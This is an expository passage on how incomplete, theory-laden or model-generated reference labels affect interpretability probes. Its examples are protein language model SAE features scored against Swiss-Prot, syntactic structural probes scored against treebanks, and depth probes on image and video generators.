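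For proteins that neither system can annotate, UniProt uses ProtNLM, a Google language model that turns an amino acid sequence into a short English description (EMBL-EBI, *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*). By 2024, ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins previously called "uncharacterized". According to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, part of ProtNLM was trained on the names of millions of UniProt proteins, so it could also have learned errors in those names.

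These systems mainly affect TrEMBL, which Simon and Zou did not use. But UniProt is also testing whether large language models can summarise papers for curators, including for Swiss-Prot entries. A study that uses all of UniProtKB already has some reference labels made by models, and needs to record which release it used.

### How InterPLM scores a feature

Simon and Zou's scores depend on how they prepared the Swiss-Prot labels and counted matches. They converted the annotations into a yes or no for every amino acid, treating unlabelled amino acids as "no". They kept only concepts found in more than 10 regions or on more than 1,500 amino acids in the first set of 25,000 proteins. They set activation thresholds from 0 to 0.8 times each feature's highest activation. They calculated F1 from precision over amino acids and recall over labelled regions, and counted a match only if F1 was above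 0.5 in both sets of proteins.

Counting by region raised recall from 0.011 to 1.0 for the feature that responds to two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It also makes the test easier to pass. A feature that is active at least once in every labelled region has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is its precision. This exceeds 0.5 whenever p is above one third, so the feature could be wrong at almost two thirds of the positions where it is active and still count as a match.

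A feature can also easily activate in a long region by chance. A feature that activated at random on 1% of amino acids would activate at least once in a region of 200 amino acids 87% of the time. For long domains, then, excluding bad matches depends mainly on precision, the measure that missing labels distort.

The gap between 2,548 matching SAE features and 46 matching neurons also depends on what is counted. The SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, and the matches make up 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. Counting distinct concepts is more informative, because many features can match the same concept. SAE features matched 143 concepts and neurons matched 15, which is still a large difference.

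Swiss-Prot contains many closely related proteins, and Simon and Zou report no step to keep relatives in the same set. Confirming matches on the second set of proteins therefore doesn't show whether a feature works on unfamiliar families.

In the control with shuffled weights, no feature matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched individual amino acid types. An SAE can evidently recover amino acid identity even from a network with shuffled weights, so the matches to biological concepts in the trained network must have needed more than that. But the control can't show whether a feature follows a protein's function or the sequence pattern behind a PROSITE rule, because a network would have to learn either one.

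### Missing labels counted as negatives

Suppose a database marks a fraction c of the true cases, chosen at random, and no false ones. The number of positions the probe flags stays the same, but only a fraction c of its correct predictions count as correct, so its measured precision is c times its true precision. Recall doesn't change, because the probe finds the same share of the marked cases as of all cases.

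Suppose 900 amino acids belong to binding sites, and a probe flags 800 amino acids, 720 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.85. If the database marks only 60% of the true cases, or 540, and the probe flags 432 of those, measured recall is still 432/540 = 0.8, but measured precision falls to 432/800 = 0.54 and F1 to 0.64. Of the 368 apparent false positives, 288 are binding-site amino acids that the database doesn't mark.

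If a database labels a fraction c of the true cases, even a perfect probe has a measured precision of c, so its F1 is at most 2c/(1 + c). At 60% coverage, the maximum is 0.75. Below one-third coverage, the maximum is under 0.5, and a feature that follows the property exactly cannot pass InterPLM's cut-off of 0.5.

Simon and Zou tested features against Swiss-Prot's labels for helices, strands and turns, the basic local shapes of a protein chain, but none of these appear in their list of matched concepts. Yet they cite earlier work in which probes could predict such shapes from a protein model's activations. Missing labels may explain the absence, because Swiss-Prot marks these shapes only where an experiment has determined the protein's structure. If one protein in ten had such a structure, a perfect helix feature would have a measured precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. Alternatively, each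 SAE feature may respond to only one kind of helix, which would lower its recall.

A researcher can reduce the error from missing labels by choosing the negatives instead of counting everything unlabelled as a "no". *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested features on 5,000 proteins with a given function and an equal number of unrelated proteins. If 2% of the supposedly unrelated proteins had the function, a perfect feature would still have a measured precision of 0.98.

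However, testing on equal numbers of proteins with and without the function can overstate precision. A feature that fires on every protein with the function and on 2% of those without it has a precision of 0.98 on such a test, but it would have a precision of 0.34 in a database where one protein in a hundred has the function. Liu and colleagues also used function labels from Swiss-Prot to train their features, so the good match partly shows that the features learned the labels.

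### Omissions that follow a pattern

Databases rarely omit labels at random. They are more likely to have labels for proteins that many people have studied, or that closely resemble a studied one. These cases may be easier or harder for the probe than the rest, in which case the missing labels change its measured recall as well as its precision. The table shows how the probe from the binding-site example would score under four references. The last three each mark 540 of the 900 sites and differ only in which sites they mark.

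| Reference | Marked sites found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 720 of 900 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 60% marked at random | 432 of 540 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 60% marked, mostly easy for the probe | 500 of 540 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 60% marked, mostly hard for the probe | 380 of 540 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Dividing measured precision by c gives the true precision only in the random case. In the "easy" case it would give 1.04, which is impossible because precision cannot exceed 1.

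Omissions can also make a score too high. Suppose a PROSITE profile recognises 540 of the 900 sites and misses the rest because they belong to distant relatives with unusual sequences. A feature that responds to the same pattern would find exactly those 540 sites and score 1.0 on every measure against the profile's labels, although its true recall is 0.6. Protein language models learn from patterns in related sequences, much as profiles do, so this is a realistic concern for labels that come from rules.

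Coverage also varies between concepts. A rule can add a domain label to every protein that matches a profile, while a label for a newly discovered chemical modification may exist only where someone ran the experiment. If F1 is high for the domain and low for the modification, the difference may therefore reflect how biologists made the labels rather than what the network learned.

### Disagreements as discoveries

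The motif that Simon and Zou found in InterPro but not in Swiss-Prot was a Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. The feature responds to a single amino acid in this motif, and every other protein that strongly activated the feature had the Nudix label. Another feature responds to a stretch of about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which occur in enzymes that cut other proteins. It was active on a protein that lacked the domain's label in Swiss-Prot but had the domain listed in InterPro.

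InterPro is at best a partly independent check on Swiss-Prot's labels. It includes PROSITE's profiles, and Swiss-Prot uses PROSITE's rules to write domain labels. According to *UniProt* (2014), InterPro also includes two collections of family profiles made within UniProt, and creating them is closely tied to curating Swiss-Prot entries for studied proteins. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing sequences, and ESM-2 is also trained on sequences.

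A Nudix box is a pattern in the sequence, so a match to a well-tested profile is good evidence that a protein contains one. The match is weaker evidence that the protein performs the reaction typical of the family, given the overpredictions that Schnoes and colleagues found. The InterPro matches also show only that the motif and the domain occur somewhere in each protein, not that they occur where the features were active. Since InterPro already listed both, the features revealed gaps in Swiss-Prot's records rather than new biology.

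InterPro is less helpful for binding sites. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder count about 428 million assignments of domains to proteins, but fewer than 6 million of binding sites. In their third example, Simon and Zou used one protein's labels to propose binding sites for a sugar-carrying molecule in related bacterial enzymes that lacked such labels. They say these proposals still need validation.

Simon and Zou write that false positives "often indicate missing annotations", but they don't report how many they checked. Measured precision alone can't show how many are correct, because that also depends on the database's coverage. In the binding-site example, the probe has a measured precision of 0.54 and 368 apparent false positives. If coverage is 60%, 78% of those are correct. If coverage is 90%, the true precision is 0.6 and only 13% are correct.

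UniProt invited researchers to predict missing metal-binding sites computationally and supplied a test set of a million proteins. Several groups took part, and Bateman and colleagues report that all of the predictions contained many false positives, which suggests caution about filling in missing labels this way.

If a match counts as a success and a mismatch as a discovery, no result can count against the feature. A fair estimate needs a random sample of the disagreements, including those from features with mediocre scores, and a judge who doesn't know which positions the feature flagged. For a claim about function, the judge needs evidence other than sequence similarity, such as a laboratory assay.

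### A larger model matches more labels

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied InterPLM's scoring to the 8-million and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2. They tested 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and trained two kinds of SAE on each network. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups. Each group must reconstruct the activation without the later features, so the first groups tend to learn broad patterns.

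On the larger network, each kind of SAE had a feature with an F1 above 0.5 for 233 concepts (48.9%). On the smaller network, the two kinds had such a feature for 15.1% and 20.0% of concepts. The table gives the number of concepts matched in each category. The row above the total is the remainder after subtracting the categories that Parsan and colleagues name.

| Category | Concepts | 3B Matryoshka | 3B TopK | 8M Matryoshka | 8M TopK |
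|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Motifs | 37 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Targeting peptides | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Other features | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Remaining concepts | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 476 | 233 | 233 | 72 | 95 |

Missing labels can't easily explain the gap between the two networks, since both were scored against the same reference, and random omissions lower the precision of both by the same factor. But the labels may explain why the gap is mostly in domains, which account for about 89% of the additional matches with either kind of SAE, although they make up only 54% of the concepts. Outside domains, the larger network matched about 18% of concepts and the smaller one about 10%.

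Domains are also the easiest labels for rules to copy to every member of a family. The gain is therefore good evidence that the larger network has features that follow protein families more closely, but much weaker evidence that it has learned more about what individual amino acids do. The 98 concepts with no match at either size probably include many binding sites and chemical modifications. Perhaps neither network represents them, or their labels are too incomplete for any feature to reach 0.5.

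Parsan and colleagues also compared the networks without using Swiss-Prot. They tested how well each network's outputs predict which distant parts of a protein touch, and the larger network did better on a sample of 50 proteins. This comparison supports the view that the larger network holds more information about proteins, but it doesn't test whether the SAE features carry the meanings that Swiss-Prot gives them.

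Some of the gap may come from the SAEs. Simon and Zou matched 143 of 433 concepts, or 33%, on the same 8-million-parameter network, well above the 15% to 20% that Parsan and colleagues found. The two studies used somewhat different concepts, and Simon and Zou trained SAEs on all six layers and chose the best for each layer by its match with Swiss-Prot. Parsan and colleagues gave both networks SAEs with 20,480 features, of which about 100 were active at a time. This compresses the larger network's activations heavily, but the smaller network's less, because it has only 320 numbers per amino acid. An SAE tuned to the smaller network might have narrowed the gap without any change to the network or the labels.

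## Labels from expert annotators

Linguists who annotate the syntax of a sentence label every word, so missing labels are less of a problem than in protein databases, which leave many true facts unmarked. The labels still depend on which grammar the linguist follows. They can also depend on whether the linguist started from scratch or corrected the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure.

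### From trees to targets

A dependency tree attaches every word in a sentence except one, the root, to another word called its head. Each attachment has a label, such as "subject" or "object". In "She ate the pizza with a fork", the root is "ate". "She", "pizza" and "fork" attach to "ate", "the" attaches to "pizza", and "with" and "a" attach to "fork". A treebank is a collection of sentences with their trees. Many treebanks come from Universal Dependencies (UD), a project that applies one annotation scheme to many languages. The Penn Treebank, the usual benchmark for English, records nested phrases instead, and researchers convert these into dependencies with a program.

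The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, takes its targets from the distances between words in the tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) defines this distance as the number of steps from one word to the other, ignoring direction. "She" and "with" are three steps apart, by way of "ate" and "fork". The probe is a matrix B, and training adjusts it so that

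d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

comes close to the tree distance between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their activations. Training minimises the absolute difference between the two distances, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence. Connecting the words so that the total predicted distance is as small as possible then gives a tree. The usual score, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) explains, is the share of the treebank's connections that this tree recovers. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe to predict each word's depth, its number of steps from the root, which indicates which of two connected words is the head.

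One wrong attachment affects many of the probe's targets. If an annotator attaches "fork" to "pizza", as if the pizza came with a fork, the distance changes by one step for 12 of the sentence's 21 word pairs. The score changes less. A probe that recovered the right tree would score 5/6, because only one of the six connections in the label is wrong.

### Which grammar the labels follow

Linguists don't all agree on what a correct tree looks like. In the phrase "has chased the cat from the room", UD treats "chased" as the root and attaches "room" directly to it, with "from" as a marker on "room". An alternative scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes "has" the root, and attaches "from" to "chased" and "room" to "from". UD tends to connect content words directly, which makes trees more alike across languages, while SUD gives function words a larger role, which brings out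 differences in how languages build sentences.

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this choice affects a probe's score. It combined the distance and depth probes to extract directed trees from two language models, multilingual BERT and ELMo, in 13 languages, once with UD trees and once with SUD trees converted from them. It measured the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words attached to the right head.

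BERT's average score across the languages was 3 points higher with UD than with SUD at layer 7, and 4 points higher when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. The gap was 10 points or more for Italian and Japanese, but in some layers scores were higher with SUD for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest one left the gap almost unchanged.

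UD's advantage may be due to its shorter trees, so it isn't clear evidence that BERT's activations follow UD's grammar. The average longest path from the root is 4.20 steps in UD trees and 5.91 in SUD trees. Across languages, the increase in height from UD to SUD had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's advantage. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on top of BERT, the parsers did about equally well on both schemes (89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD), so SUD trees don't seem harder to learn in general. They may still be harder for this kind of probe, which has to express a tree as distances between frozen activations. The parsers didn't have that constraint, and training them also adjusted BERT.

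The same BERT model scored 71 against UD labels and 69 against SUD labels on the same Russian sentences, and neither set of labels was wrong.

A probe can also pick up distinctions that its labels lack. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on an English UD treebank for 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured the predicted distance between "he" or "him" and the verb that follows in questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" By their analysis, UD puts the two words one step apart in all three. In every model, at most layers, the predicted distance was shorter with "think" than with "see", and longer with "expect". Scoring against UD would count these differences as errors, but Chen and Chin interpret them as signs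 of structure described by another theory of grammar.

The labels could still explain part of the pattern. Chen and Chin note that under another analysis, "him" attaches to "expect", which puts it farther from "eat". They checked their distances with an automatic parser that uses a similar but not identical scheme. If the training treebank's annotators attached such pronouns to the main verb, the probe could have learned the longer distance from their labels.

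Annotators can also apply the same scheme differently. To build *UD-English-CHILDES* (2025), a treebank of conversations with children, three linguistics graduate students had to correct and harmonise the annotations of three existing UD treebanks.

### Repeated words in the test set

Correct labels can give a misleading score if the test set repeats the training set. Such repetition is common in edge probing, where a probe receives the activations of a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases and assigns a label such as a part of speech. Probes on randomised networks often score nearly as well on these tests as probes on trained ones, which critics attribute to the probe learning the task itself.

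Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) offer a different explanation in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. They examined 17 datasets covering 10 tasks and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. For part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank, memorising the training labels was enough to classify 97% of the test words. The "annotation artifacts" in the paper's title are mostly these repetitions, not mistakes by annotators.

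Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the test items that memorisation could solve. On the Penn Treebank tags, with a probe that had one hidden layer, BERT's accuracy fell from about 97% to 84%, and a randomised copy's fell from about 83% to 49%. These results show that the gap between the two was small on the full test set largely because of repeated words. The filtered scores don't estimate accuracy on ordinary text, though, because the filter removes the items that are easiest for a network that preserves only each word's identity.

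The explanation works less well for predicting whether two words are connected in the dependency tree, the task closest to the structural probe's. With a linear probe on the filtered Penn Treebank data, BERT scored 64% and its randomised copy 63%. When the probe had a hidden layer, they scored 87% and 80%.

### What agreement between annotators measures

Researchers often judge expert labels by having two people annotate the same sentences and counting how often their labels match. Some adjust for chance with Cohen's kappa, (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa doesn't adjust for the agreement that can arise when two annotators correct the same parser output and both leave a mistake in place.

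Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured agreement between annotators who did not start from a parser's output. They cite early tests for the Penn Treebank in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when working from scratch and on 96.5% when correcting a tagger's output. Their own annotators were five students with training in linguistics and months of practice. Two students annotated each of 300 Wall Street Journal sentences (7,227 tokens) from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of those annotations.

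The reviewed versions agreed on 95.65% of part-of-speech tags and 94.17% of heads. The labelled attachment score (LAS), which requires both the head and the type of connection to match, was 90.33%, up from 88.32% before the review. Parsers of the time matched the treebank on more than 94% of heads, and taggers on more than 97% of tags. Berzak and colleagues concluded that parsing might be reaching the level of human agreement, though the parsers' scores were based on a somewhat different dependency scheme.

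A probe can score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. Where they disagree, at most one is right, so their average accuracy can be as high as the midpoint between the agreement rate and 100%. For heads, the agreement rate is 94.17%, so the midpoint is 97.1%. If the two annotators are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent and rarely coincide, each is right about √0.9417 = 97.0% of the time. A perfect probe scored against one annotator's labels would then get about 97%. A probe that had learned that annotator's habits could score higher.

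Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy either, since two annotators who have learned the same wrong rule will agree perfectly. Berzak and colleagues also point out that agreement isn't fixed, since more training or better guidelines could raise it.

### Correcting a parser's output

Treebank projects for German, French, Arabic and many other languages have followed the Penn Treebank and started from automatic output. This saves time but risks anchoring, where people's judgements move towards a value they have already seen. Berzak and colleagues tested for anchoring with 360 sentences (6,979 tokens) from essays by learners of English.

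For each sentence, they randomly assigned the five students to different jobs. One annotated the sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result to produce a human gold standard (trusted reference labels). A third corrected the output of the Turbo tagger and parser, and a fourth corrected that of the Stanford tagger and RBG parser. The fifth ranked the three versions wherever they differed. None of the students knew which annotations came from a parser. Reviewers had to explicitly approve or change each word's annotation, so they couldn't skip one by accident.

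The table gives each parser's LAS against the three gold standards.

| Gold standard | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers score almost the same against the human version, but each clearly outscores the other against its own corrected output. Turbo gains 6.87 points against its own corrected output and 2.13 points against RBG's. Berzak and colleagues attribute the 2.13 points to choices that both parsers make and reviewers tend to accept, which they call parser-shared bias. The other 4.74 points are specific to Turbo. RBG's gain of 5.82 points consists of 2.81 shared and 3.01 specific points. Turbo's output differed from the human version on about 18% of words, but its reviewers changed only about 11% of all words.

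Higher scores alone don't prove that the corrected versions are worse, since reviewers may have kept correct answers where the human annotators had made mistakes. The rankings help show whether they are worse. Where the versions disagreed about a word's head, the judges preferred the human choice to Turbo's 64% of the time and to RBG's 61% of the time. They also tended to prefer the human version's relation labels and part-of-speech tags, although their preference for the human tags over RBG's was not statistically significant.

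The judges' preference for the human version was much stronger where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made. They favoured the human version in 74% to 85% of these cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. Where both parsers had made the same choice, the judges favoured the human version for 58% of heads and only about 52% of tags and relation labels. Most of the parser-specific effect therefore seems to be error, but much of the shared effect may not be. The human version had an advantage in this comparison, because two people had worked on it and only one had corrected each parser's output.

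Labels can therefore carry a tool's errors even if an expert has approved every one. Suppose a parser often attaches phrases like "with a fork" to the wrong word, and annotators miss some of these mistakes. A probe that learns the remaining mistakes can get a higher score. The effect can be as large as the differences that probing studies report. Turbo's UAS rose by 4.57 points when it was scored against its own corrected output, more than the 3 or 4 points between UD and SUD in Kulmizev and colleagues' averages. A probe would usually gain less, because it is unlikely to make as many of the parser's errors as the parser itself.

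### When pre-annotation helps

Other evidence is more favourable to pre-annotation. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on eight Czech texts of 1,250 words each. Two annotators worked on each text from scratch, and two others corrected a parser's output. The people who wrote the annotation guidelines then settled the disagreements among all four to produce a gold standard. A parser error could therefore go unnoticed only if the annotators working from scratch had made it too.

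Without other aids, annotators reached a UAS of 96.5 whether they started from the parser's output or worked from scratch. The LAS was 95.0 with the parser and 94.5 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average, and annotators agreed more closely when they started from the parser's output. Using automatic checks together with an existing analysis of each sentence's meaning raised the LAS to between 96.6 and 96.8 with either method, a larger improvement than the parser gave.

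The quality of the parser may explain why these results differ from Berzak and colleagues'. The Czech parser had a LAS of about 91 on similar text, compared with 82 for Turbo on the learners' essays, so annotators had fewer mistakes to miss. Based on their results, Berzak and colleagues propose another way to reduce missed mistakes, in which annotators review the choices on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

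However, equally accurate annotations can contain different errors. Annotators working from scratch may make scattered mistakes, while those correcting a parser's output may leave in just as many of the parser's typical mistakes. The parser would then score higher against the corrected versions, but Mikulová and colleagues don't report whether it did. Their parser is built on RobeCzech, a Czech language model, and they plan to use it to help annotate a treebank of about two million words. Anyone who later probes RobeCzech with that treebank will be using labels that RobeCzech helped produce.

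Small projects may have no second annotator to catch such errors. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes a treebank of medieval inventories from Marseille, written in Latin mixed with Occitan. In each of nine rounds, a parser analysed about 200 sentences, Pizzorno corrected them, and a new parser was trained on all the corrections so far. The LAS rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on 200 other sentences, whose syntax labels were also corrected parser output. Anchoring can't explain most of this gain, but it could have added a few points to the final score.

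Pizzorno was the only annotator and so could not measure agreement between annotators. Pizzorno instead compared decisions about word sequences that recurred in different rounds, and 99.65% matched in both head and relation label. This shows that the annotation was consistent, but an annotator who repeatedly accepted the same parser error would also get a high match rate. Pizzorno also suggests measuring progress by the fall in the share of words that need correction. That share falls when the parser improves, but it would also fall if the annotator became more willing to accept the parser's output.

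### Suggestions from language models

Language models can now pre-annotate data for almost any labelling task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of pre-annotation in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who marked themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some groups saw suggestions from a language model and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

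On 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same comparison. The suggestions didn't save time, but they changed the labels. Annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions.

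Llama also scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its score against labels from unaided people. Like the two parsers, the models seem to agree on labels that people working alone don't choose. But these results don't show how strongly a language model would influence expert syntax labels, because the themes often allowed more than one reasonable answer and the annotators were not specialists. No independent judges compared the assisted and unassisted labels, so it is unclear which were better.

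Showing suggestions later can reduce anchoring. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what texts reveal about their speakers and saw a language model's answers only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed cases where they disagreed. The model's answers included some labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for a speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

*The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025) used a similar check for Tagalog. It trained a parser on the experts' annotations and prioritized reviewing the places where the parser disagreed with them. Reviews of this kind miss errors that the model and the annotators share, and a parser trained on the annotators' labels is likely to repeat their systematic mistakes. The project therefore also checked random samples of sentences. If a project keeps the annotators' original labels, a researcher can score a probe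 against the labels from before and after the review to see how much the model's involvement changed the result.

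## Labels produced by depth estimators, parsers and language models

The scene in a generated image doesn't exist, so nobody can measure how far anything in it lies from the camera. To find out whether an image generator represents depth, researchers need a second model that estimates depth from the finished picture. For text and speech, researchers usually use model-made labels to save time, since a parser can label 100,000 sentences in the time a linguist needs for a few. All of the labelling model's mistakes enter the reference unless a person reviews the labels one by one, which catches some of them.

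### Depth in generated images

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for depth information in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, over 15 steps in this study. It works on a compressed form of the image, called the latent, which a separate network (an autoencoder) converts to and from pixels. The version they studied was trained on images without any depth data.

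Each of the 1,000 images was generated from a different prompt and different starting noise. MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single picture, gave every pixel a value proportional to the inverse of its distance. These values are relative, so they show which parts of a scene are nearer but not how many metres away they are. A second network, TRACER, marked the pixels of the salient object, the one that stands out most to a viewer.

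Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict both sets of labels, with a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each of the 15 steps. They scored the depth probes by root mean squared error and the object probes by the Dice coefficient, 2|P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|), where P is the set of pixels the probe marks and R is the set TRACER marks. The Dice coefficient is the same as F1 computed over pixels.

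The experiment used only 617 of the 1,000 images, 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them. Chen and colleagues removed sexual and violent images for ethical reasons. They also removed visibly corrupted images (about a tenth of the total) and images without depth, such as black-and-white comic art, because their labels would have been unreliable. Finally, they dropped every image in which TRACER marked no object.

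These exclusions limit the result to images that the labellers can handle. Leaving out badly distorted images was reasonable, because MiDaS and TRACER learned from natural images and their output for distorted ones would mean little. But an image can be corrupted because the activations held an incoherent layout or because later processing spoiled a coherent one, and the filtered data can't show which happened.

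Dropping the images in which TRACER marked no object also affects the average score, because a probe that marks even one pixel in such an image gets a Dice of zero. Some of these images presumably had no salient object. In others, TRACER may have missed the object, and a probe that found it would have scored zero.

The table gives the results on the test images, including a control in which Chen and colleagues probed the autoencoder instead.

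| Network probed | Step | Dice (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Randomised copy | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

MiDaS's labels are relative, so a depth error of 0.47 can't be converted to metres and is useful only for comparison. The trained network's squared error is about a quarter of the randomised copy's, so its activations clearly contain much more information about MiDaS's labels than the randomised copy's do.

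### Does the probe only imitate the labeller?

The probe was trained on MiDaS's output, so a low error might mean only that it learned to estimate depth as MiDaS does, using the activations as a source of image information. This is unlikely because a linear depth probe in this study has at most 1,280 weights, far too few to estimate depth from raw pixels. Stable Diffusion must therefore do most of the computation needed to estimate depth.

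At step 2, when the decoded image still looks like noise, the probe already outlines the salient object, and by step 5 it recovers the layout of a hotel room. Chen and colleagues ran the labellers on the same half-finished images. TRACER couldn't find the objects, and MiDaS failed until step 11. Before step 11, therefore, the probe can't be repeating what MiDaS could infer from the visible image.

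However, the comparison favours the probe, because Chen and colleagues trained it on activations from exactly that step, while MiDaS was trained on clean images. The autoencoder is a fairer control, because its probes were trained with the same labels and images. At step 5 they did about as badly as a probe on a randomised network, so a linear probe can't easily read the layout from the half-finished latent. Unlike the autoencoder, Stable Diffusion also receives the prompt, and "car in the street" suggests a road in the foreground. A typical layout for each prompt could explain part of the depth score, but it could hardly explain a Dice score of 0.84 for object outlines.

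None of this tests whether MiDaS's labels are right, because the reference at every step is MiDaS's output for the finished image. Suppose MiDaS labels landscape paintings on bedroom walls as far away, as if they were windows. By step 5, the activations may already determine that a landscape will appear on the wall. If the training images contained enough such paintings, the probe would learn to mark them as distant and be scored as correct. The early-step results show when Stable Diffusion settles the layout, but not whether the probe predicts true depth or MiDaS's estimate of it.

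It is also unclear what the true depth of a generated image would be. The best standard is probably the depth people see in it, such as which of two points looks nearer. Chen and colleagues could have estimated MiDaS's error rate by asking viewers about a few hundred pairs of points, but they report no such check.

### Editing the activations

To test whether Stable Diffusion uses this information, Chen and colleagues edited the activations while an image was forming. For each test image, they made five random shifts of the object's mask, each 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations so that the object probe's output matched the shifted mask. Stable Diffusion then finished the image, with the prompt and starting noise unchanged. They did the same for depth, using shifted depth maps over the first three steps.

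Across 1,855 interventions, the median Dice score between the shifted mask and the object in the new image was 0.69. It would have been 0.46 without an intervention, because an object in its original position still partly overlaps its shifted mask. The median depth error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

TRACER and MiDaS, which had supplied the training labels, also measured these outcomes. Both networks received only the finished images, so the edit could affect their measurements only by passing through the rest of Stable Diffusion and changing the picture. The test is therefore still good evidence that the activations affect the image.

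But any confusion in a labeller carries over from the probe to the test. Suppose TRACER relies partly on sharp focus to pick out the salient object. Many of the images have blurred backgrounds, so the probe could learn to detect focus instead of objects. The edit would then move the sharply focused region, and TRACER's mask would move with it. The published examples show whole objects in new positions, which rules this out for those images. Errors in depth are harder to see, and a second depth estimator with different training would have been a better check on the outcome.

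The baseline of 0.46 also gives a rough idea of object size. A centred square object that overlapped its shifted copy this much would fill nearly 40% of the image. A probe that marked every pixel as salient would then have a Dice of about 0.55, well above the randomised network's 0.30. The gap between 0.85 and 0.30 therefore overstates how much of the score requires information about the image, although 0.85 is still far above 0.55.

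### Depth recorded by sensors

A sensor can measure depth without a trained estimator, but only in real scenes. King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026), in *Gen4U*, therefore had to probe a video generator on real footage. They added noise to indoor videos from ScanNet, a dataset with recorded depth, and passed them once through Google DeepMind's Veo 3 with its weights frozen. They then trained a readout on Veo 3's activations to predict the depth of each pixel.

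The best combination of layer and noise level had an average relative error of 0.075. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scores, relative errors have a physical meaning, and this one is equivalent to 15 cm for a surface two metres away. The previous best result King and colleagues cite for frozen video features was 0.084.

The two studies also used their labels to test different things. King and colleagues tested whether a generator's activations contain the depth of a scene it receives, while Chen and colleagues tested for the depth of a scene it is generating, which no sensor can measure. King and colleagues also used a different probe, a readout with about 23 million trainable parameters. Its low error shows that a fairly large network can compute depth from the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the activations hold depth in a simple form.

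Depth sensors also make errors. Many indoor depth cameras project a pattern of infrared dots and calculate distance from how far each dot appears to shift sideways. The shift is inversely proportional to distance, so a fixed error in measuring it causes a depth error that grows with the square of the distance. A 1 cm error at two metres becomes about 6 cm at five metres. Glass and mirrors send the dots elsewhere, very dark surfaces absorb them, and sunlight can keep the camera from detecting them. These problems leave wrong values or holes in the depth map.

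King and colleagues score only pixels with a recorded depth between 0.001 and 10 metres. Depth files usually store a missing reading as zero, so the lower limit excludes missing readings. As with the filtered images from Stable Diffusion, the score covers only what the labeller can handle. If the reference has no readings where the mirrors are, the score would be the same whether Veo 3 represented mirrors perfectly or not at all.

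These sensor errors come from optics, so there is no obvious reason for a video generator to share them. This is the main advantage of a sensor over MiDaS, which, like the generators, learned from pictures. But a large readout trained on sensor labels can still learn the sensor's regular mistakes. If the sensor often measures the wall behind a glass door instead of the door, the readout can learn to predict the wall's depth, and this will be scored as correct when the test labels contain the same mistake.

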